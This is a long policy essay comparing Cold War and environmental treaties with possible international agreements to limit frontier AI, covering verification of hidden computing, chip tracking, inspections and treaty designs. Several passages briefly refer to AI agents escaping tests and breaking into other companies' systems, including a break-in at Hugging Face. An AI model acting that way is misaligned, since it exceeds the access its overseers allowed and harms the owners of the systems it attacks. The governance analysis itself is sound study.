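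The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. President Kennedy had won the Joint Chiefs' support for it by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did more to discourage new nuclear powers, because underground tests were much more expensive. Kimball and Boese add that once the mushroom clouds had gone, the public put less pressure on governments to ban all tests.

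### The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons, but neither wanted other countries to have them. By the end of 1964, Britain, France and China had also tested bombs. The spread of civil reactors added to the worry, because they produce plutonium. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* cites a forecast that by 1985 the world would be making enough plutonium for 15 to 20 bombs a day.

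For three years, the main obstacle to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was an American plan for a nuclear force that NATO countries would share. Soviet officials said the plan would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons, and they refused to agree to a treaty while it remained possible. By autumn 1966 the plan had lost most of its support in Washington, and American and Soviet officials began private talks. They agreed that the United States could keep its own weapons on allied territory but would not transfer control of them. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty.

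The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), places unequal obligations on its parties. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting civil material to weapons. The nuclear-weapon states promise only to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

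Governments without nuclear weapons wanted something in return for agreeing not to acquire them, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. It also barred parties from supplying nuclear material or special equipment to these countries unless the material was under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. A country that wanted nuclear power therefore had a practical reason to accept inspectors. To answer complaints that inspections would put other countries' industries at a disadvantage, the United States offered to open its own civil nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection.

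The promises were binding, but inspectors needed years to develop ways of checking them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the agency dates from 1957, but that governments agreed on its model for the new inspections only in the early 1970s. Even then, the agency mostly checked sites that governments had declared. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret weapons programme that it had run alongside its inspected facilities, and governments then gave inspectors wider powers.

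The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a better record than many people expected in the 1960s. More than 180 countries have joined, and the number with nuclear weapons has risen only from five to nine. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, while North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since American allies also had US protection and bombs are expensive.

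The United States and the Soviet Union gave up very little under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They kept adding to their arsenals until the 1980s, and their promise to negotiate disarmament has caused resentment ever since. In 1995 the parties agreed to keep the treaty in force indefinitely, but in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final conference document for the third time in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). American officials insisted on naming Iran as a country that must never have nuclear weapons. Iran objected, and also complained that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were subject to inspection.

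In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) points out that a single regional dispute caused the deadlock each time. The treaty remains in force because its obligations do not depend on these documents. But the conference president, Vietnam's Do Hung Viet, called the third failure "disastrous", and non-nuclear states may eventually lose patience with a bargain they believe the nuclear states aren't keeping.

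### Weapons in space

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American and Soviet planners considered putting nuclear weapons into orbit. In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear device about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The radiation damaged several satellites, including American and British ones, which showed that a weapon in space could also harm the side that used it.

The space agreement began as a political declaration. In October 1963, ten weeks after the test ban was signed, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on all states not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. Both superpowers had already said they did not intend to. American officials had earlier wanted to inspect rockets before launch, but they accepted the promise without inspections.

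The United States and the Soviet Union could accept a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit because a bomb in orbit is a poor weapon. It passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to aim and maintain than a missile on land. Each government already had missiles that could reach the other's territory in about half an hour, so neither expected to gain much by cheating.

In the Outer Space Treaty of January 1967, the two governments and many others turned this promise into law. Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon, and reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes. Another article bars countries from claiming territory there. That ban helped calm the race to the Moon, because a country that landed second could not be shut out.

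The negotiators disagreed about access to bases on the Moon, which the Americans wanted open at all times. They settled for reciprocal visits after reasonable advance notice. There is no right to inspect satellites. From the ground, governments can track objects in orbit but cannot easily tell what is inside a satellite.

The ban is narrow. It permits spy satellites and conventional weapons in orbit, and it does not apply to missiles that only pass through space. The Soviet Union took advantage of this with a system designed to bring a warhead down before it completed an orbit of the Earth. In November 1967, a few weeks after the treaty took effect, McNamara revealed the system and said it did not break the ban. He apparently preferred to read the ban narrowly rather than start a dispute that could have wrecked the agreement.

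No country is known to have placed a nuclear weapon in orbit since the Outer Space Treaty banned it in 1967. That may change. In 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Governments gave up orbital bombs when they were useless, but such bombs would be useful now if satellites have become so valuable that destroying them could decide a war.

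### Biological weapons

The ban on biological weapons began with similar reasoning but had much worse results. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned using them in war, but many governments still made and stored them. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its own, whatever the Soviet Union did. He said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable" consequences.

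Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, since the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs are slow and can infect the army that spreads them. American officials also had a competitive reason to want a ban, because biological weapons are cheap and could help a poor country threaten a superpower.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, binds its parties never to develop, produce or store biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because it bans a whole class of weapon, it is on paper one of the deepest agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. However, it does not provide for inspections. Britain had proposed letting the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the two rivals left that out of their final draft. A government that suspects a violation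 can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it opened for signature and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and was presented as a civilian drug and vaccine research organisation. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

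Distrust appears to have contributed to the Soviet Union's continued work on biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement that the American programme was ending and assumed that the Americans were hiding their work better. Inspections could have shown Soviet leaders that the programme had ended. In a trust game, a promise that the other side can't check may leave it as suspicious as before. But Soviet leaders also thought these weapons were worth having, so they might have continued even if they had known that the Americans had stopped.

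Checking would have been hard even with inspectors. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a small stock can become a large one within days. Negotiators worked on inspection rules from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft. American officials said the rules would not catch cheats and could expose secrets. American drug companies had lobbied against such rules since the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets, as Belfield recounts.

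The Biological Weapons Convention did not restrain the Soviet Union, the rival it mattered most to restrain, but it has probably helped to make biological weapons disreputable. Nearly 190 countries belong to it, and no government openly defends such weapons.

### The ozone layer

In the dispute over the ozone layer, the rivals were mainly trading partners. American and European companies dominated production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments preferred a cap on production capacity, which their companies were not yet fully using, and each side promoted the kind of rule that would cost its own industry least.

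The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was a binding treaty, but it required its parties only to take "appropriate measures" and cooperate on research, not to cut CFCs. In that respect it resembled the vaguer AI declarations, though it also set up regular meetings and a procedure for adding stricter rules.

Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs were responsible, but the "ozone hole" made the danger much easier to imagine. In September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The Soviet Union joined after winning an allowance for factories it was already building.

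Industry had also changed its position. In 1986 the American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced its support for international limits. It had been looking for substitutes, and it had more to fear from strict rules in the United States alone, which would have let foreign competitors undercut it. A common rule removed that disadvantage and created a market for the substitutes.

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Within a year of its taking effect, parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and further restrictions followed. As more countries joined, producers in countries that stayed out had fewer customers, which removed much of the profit from leaving restraint to others. The protocol also took effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no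 small group had to act alone.

These rules did not satisfy poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out, and they could have cancelled out much of the benefit by equipping their populations with CFC refrigerators. In London in 1990, richer countries agreed to a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and up to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

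Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals, and a committee deals with those that miss their targets, usually starting with advice and money rather than punishment. Scientists can check these reports by measuring the atmosphere, because every country's CFCs mix into the same air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and the emissions soon fell.

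Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around 2066. Governments could strengthen the rules every few years as science and substitutes improved, so they did not have to agree on a complete ban in 1987.

### Five conditions

The table compares the agreements on five conditions that might have helped rivals accept limits. "Small military value" means governments expected to lose little military strength by keeping the agreement. The entries are judgements about conditions at the time of the negotiations, and historians could reasonably dispute several.

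| Agreement | Shared harm | Small military value | Verification | Recent shock | Rewards for joining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon declaration, 1899 | Weak | Yes in 1899; no by 1907 | Easy, since bombing is visible | None | None | Lapsed in 1905; major powers refused the renewal |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Strong | No | None that both sides would accept | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Peaceful atomic energy | No agreement |
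| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Strong | Yes, because underground tests continued | From outside the country | Cuban missile crisis | Few | Atmospheric tests by the three original parties ended |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Strong | Yes for the superpowers; no for many others | IAEA inspections, weak at first | China's first test in 1964 | Nuclear technology | Five nuclear powers became nine |
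| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Moderate | Yes | Tracking from the ground, but no inspection of satellites | Nuclear test in space in 1962 | Access to space for all | No known nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Strong | Yes for the United States; no for the Soviet Union | None | None | Weak promises of scientific exchange | Large Soviet violation |
| Vienna and Montreal, 1985–87 | Strong | Yes | Reports and measurements of the air | Ozone hole | Trade, extra time and money | Near-complete phase-out |

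The agreements that constrained the leading rivals most reliably required a small military sacrifice and gave outsiders some way to check compliance. Shared harm and a recent shock were not enough, since both were at their strongest in 1946, when the rivals failed to agree on anything. Governments abandoned the balloon declaration when aircraft became useful, even though anyone could have seen a breach, so verification alone was not enough either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required a large sacrifice from many countries, but it offered them rewards and required much less of the superpowers.

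Seven agreements are too few to test five conditions, because almost any theory would fit some of them. The agreements are also well known, and were chosen because each shows something different. Including the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 would make inspections look more achievable, since governments accepted intrusive ones for weapons that armies had used on a large scale. Agreement would look rarer if the list included more of the talks that never produced a text.

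The cases are also not independent, because the same two governments dominated most of them and learned from each attempt. Gromyko, who answered Baruch in 1946, signed the test ban for the Soviet Union in 1963. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise readers to focus more on how officials formed their beliefs and made their decisions than on whether the talks succeeded.

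## Which conditions behind those agreements hold for AI

Frontier AI meets some of the five conditions better than others. Governments have had a recent shock, and they can offer valuable benefits to countries that join an agreement. But they disagree about how much of the harm they share, they expect large military benefits from AI, and they can check only part of what a rival is doing.

### Shared harm

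An AI agent that escapes from a test can attack computers in any country, and a terrorist can use a model built on another continent. The United States and China therefore share some of the danger, whichever of them builds the next frontier model. Trump and Xi's talk of "minimum guardrails" in November 2026 suggests that both partly accept this.

Governments disagree about how large the danger from AI is. Research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* contrasts the disagreement over AI with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. Some harms also fall on only one side. For example, a model that finds flaws in an enemy's power grid threatens the enemy and helps the model's owner. Governments share the dangers of criminals using AI and of losing control of it much more than they share the danger from each other's armies.

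### Military value

Rivals have mostly kept agreements that required them to give up little military strength, and few generals would expect that of an agreement to limit frontier AI. *AI and Arms Control*, from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that a ban on all military uses is probably infeasible because AI has so many civilian applications. It considers limits on particular uses possible, and the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launches is one example. A cap on the size of training runs would require governments to give up far more, since it would hold back drones, codebreaking and drug research.

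A weapon that its owner can't control has limited value, which was part of Nixon's case for giving up biological weapons. AI agents that break into another company's systems during a test would not be dependable in military use. If officials came to think that the next generation of models would be even harder to control, they would have less to lose by delaying it. So far, most officials seem to think engineers will fix the control problem.

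### What an inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why states often refuse arms control. A state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors in, but they argue that it often refuses because inspectors would learn too much.

In the model, one state might build weapons and another might monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough that the second state would probably catch any cheating, but not so much that it would rather use the information to attack or arm itself. If inspections revealed only whether the first state was complying, the two could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. When inspections reveal much more than that, there may be no level of openness that satisfies both sides.

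Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections.

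Vaynman and a colleague later compared 24 military technologies and found that this trade-off depends on how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so it needs close inspection. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of an economy, and inspectors learn little else there. Military satellites are hard to tell from civilian ones, and both kinds are widely used. Cold War talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Vaynman and the colleague place AI in the same position as satellites and suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of possession, although governments would then discover a violation only after the damage.

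That pessimism applies most strongly to rules for military AI alone. A limit on all large training runs would treat a bank's model and an army's model alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. But inspections could still expose secrets. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a leaked training method could erase much of that lead. China would worry that an inspector who counted its chips might also find out which ones had been smuggled in, and that Washington could use that information to tighten its export controls.

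### Finding hidden computers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking the computing that a country declares and checking that it isn't hiding more. Hidden computing is easiest to find when a lot of it is in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare sites by the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match their computing power. The first three rows of the table give their estimates, and the last row comes from Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

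| Size in H100 chips | What an observer might notice | Chance of finding it if nobody disguises it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts of power; cooling equipment too large for the building | Good |
| 1,000 | Coolers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Poor |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |
| Fewer than 8 | Nothing distinctive | Almost none |

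The top row is based on a single analysis of satellite images. A computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. A government that disguised its buildings might hide a site of 10,000 chips or more, though Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on how much computing a training run is allowed to use. The proposals reviewed would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If each chip managed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a site with 10,000 chips would pass the lowest limit in three days and the highest in about eight years. Better algorithms will reduce the computing that a dangerous model needs, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and sites too small for satellites to find could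 eventually exceed it.

Following the chips may work better than searching for buildings, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends. Only three companies make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the final packaging. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Tracking chips early would make a secret data centre less likely later, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). But a register kept at TSMC would miss chips made in Chinese factories, so China would have to admit inspectors to those factories too.

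Governments could practise verification on chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera around a foreign data centre to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer said. These tours would test the methods, but only on foreign data centres, since the exporting country would not open its own.

### Checking what the chips are doing

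Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check declarations about computing use. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. These need little new technology, and physical inspections are also possible now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But inspectors can see that chips are running without knowing what they are calculating, and loyal staff may keep quiet.

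The other three methods are technical. Chips could record their own activity, devices on network cables could copy the data passing between chips, or sensors could measure power use while a trusted computer repeats part of the declared work. In principle, such equipment could report only whether a developer had followed the rules, which would ease the conflict between openness and secrecy. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

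A large part of the difficulty with verification is trust in the equipment. China has little reason to trust a monitoring feature designed by Nvidia, and the United States would feel the same about one from Huawei. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic that avoids this problem. Work on sensors is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200, including periods when training was hidden among the ordinary work of answering users, but a frontier cluster has many thousands of chips.

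No instrument can yet measure whether a model is safe. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent for AI. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. An inspector could therefore confirm that a developer had run a test, which many declarations call for, but not that the model would behave well afterwards.

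Research is even harder to monitor because it can require little computing power. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Only some tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so auditors could work inside the main companies, as government inspectors have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. But as AI systems take over more of the research, there will be fewer people to interview or to report a secret project.

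The strictest rule may be the easiest to verify. Where inspectors can't tell what a set of chips is doing, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest switching the set off and checking that it stays off. Governments find it much easier to agree to develop AI carefully, because they keep its benefits, but inspectors then have to judge what counts as careful while the chips are running.

### A shock and some rewards

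The break-in at Hugging Face shocked governments. A year earlier, Baker and colleagues had suggested that a near-miss could turn a disputed view of AI's dangers into a consensus, as the Cuban missile crisis helped to do for nuclear weapons. So far, the summer's incidents have led countries without frontier developers to use firmer language and the two leading countries to set up an incident channel. The shock was much smaller than Hiroshima, which was not enough to bring about an agreement on nuclear weapons in 1946, and its influence may fade before negotiators can use it.

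Governments can offer better rewards for joining than they could for most earlier agreements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A few suppliers could therefore deny chips to any country that refused to join.

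The leading countries are harder to reward. The United States could offer China better chips, but it withholds them to stay ahead. Reliable checks on how buyers use the chips might make a trade possible, and Baker and colleagues add that American companies would gain sales. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led jointly from Beijing and Cambridge, criticizes export controls for reducing opportunities for cooperation. The controls may also make American chips a weaker incentive, because each year of restrictions gives China another reason to make its own chips and less need for American ones.

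### Companies, speed and copies

Frontier AI also differs from the earlier technologies in who builds it, how fast it changes and how easily it spreads.

Governments built the bombs, but private companies build AI models, which could make inspections easier because Coe and Vaynman expect civilian sites in a country with a free press to hold fewer military secrets. This advantage is smaller in China, where the state conceals more, and it shrinks in the United States as developers take on more military work. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons, and AI developers have at least as much influence in Washington. A treaty would bind these companies only through national law, so each government would have to trust the other's regulators as well as its diplomats.

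The best AI models change within months, but treaties usually take years to negotiate. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation that regulators review computing thresholds as often as every couple of months, which is too often for a conference of ministers. Governments could write a treaty that leaves the numbers to a technical body, much as the EU's AI Act leaves revisions to the AI Office, but they would then be accepting limits they had not yet seen. Diplomacy can sometimes be quick, though. Negotiators finished the test ban in ten days once the dispute over inspections was no longer an obstacle.

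Unlike plutonium, an AI model can be copied. A state that wants plutonium must make it or steal it, and theft leaves the owner with less. Someone who steals a model copies a file, so the owner still has the model and may never notice the theft. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by an estimated 3 to 12 months, so a safeguard that only the leading companies adopt may delay the spread of a capability by a year at most. Even after a model has spread, serving millions of users or running thousands of agents requires many chips. Governments can therefore limit the scale of a copied model's use more easily than they can recover the copies.

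### An agency like the IAEA

Belfield hopes to build an international agency on the safety institutes. It would set common standards, help countries use AI and eventually inspect data centres. Smaller countries would benefit most, since they could rely on its findings without having to trust the United States or China.

An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would have little power over the countries leading in AI. The IAEA tracks nuclear material, a method that suits chips better than models. It concentrates on states that have promised not to build bombs, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the leading countries. The IAEA also can't force a state to comply. It can report violations to the Security Council, but *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that countries with vetoes, such as the United States and China, can protect themselves and their allies there.

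Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on whether the agency should belong to the United Nations. The World Internet Conference wants a system centred on the UN. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) lists the UN's role among the main disagreements between the two governments.

### Chips in return for restraint

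Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is based on the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified the country's rules for frontier AI. Governments would begin with a register of numbered chips, then add random audits, and later build controls into the hardware.

This would give most countries a practical reason to accept inspections and make it harder for developers to move to whichever country had the weakest rules. It would do little about the race between the United States and China, because China makes chips of its own and would see an agreement run by American allies as another form of export control. Countries without frontier models might also resent a bargain that left the leaders ahead, as many non-nuclear states have resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the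 agreement would weaken if developers learned to train frontier models with far fewer chips, or with chips spread across many sites.

### A general treaty with stricter protocols

Governments could instead start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and a procedure for adding detailed protocols. The ozone agreements developed this way. The approach is suitable when governments disagree and the science is unsettled, because they can make the clearest promises binding first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, similarly leaves some details for governments to settle separately, as they did for nuclear inspections.

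Framework conventions risk never getting past general duties. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose proposal Scholefield and colleagues summarise, would reduce that risk by listing the protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them. The missed deadline for the Seoul thresholds shows that a timetable may not be enough. A convention would at least oblige governments to keep meeting, whereas each summit host can drop whatever the previous host started.

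Governments may be more willing to join a strict protocol if they know how it ends. Finke recommends limiting training for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre. This would give the other countries some time to respond before a newcomer caught up. Although an exit clause makes a treaty easier to sign, it also makes it easier for countries to leave just when the race becomes close.

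### Promises that wait for rivals

A government that fears being the only one to hold back could make a promise that takes effect only when its rivals join. The Montreal Protocol had a rule of this kind, based on shares of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could use shares of computing power instead. According to the United Nations panel's figures for the largest clusters, a treaty that took effect only after countries with 86% of that computing power had joined would need both the United States and China.

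A conditional promise removes the risk of going first. In the two-state game, if each government thinks a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as winning would be good, both race and each gets a payoff of 0.275. A government that makes a conditional promise loses nothing if its rival refuses to sign, and if both sign and keep their word, each gets 0.5. A conditional promise might also have suited Anthropic, which withdrew its promise to pause partly because its competitors had made no such promise.

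The rule also gives each of the two governments a veto, and either could demand concessions in return for signing. They might find it easier to sign the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, because it wouldn't commit them to a pause in advance. Developers above a certain size would have to accept audits, and pause only if the auditors found an unacceptable risk. But both governments would have to trust the auditors' judgement, which depends on tests that can't yet show a model is safe.

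Waiting for a rival to sign also doesn't prevent cheating afterwards. In the same example, a small penalty would deter cheating, but only if the rival had a good chance of noticing it.
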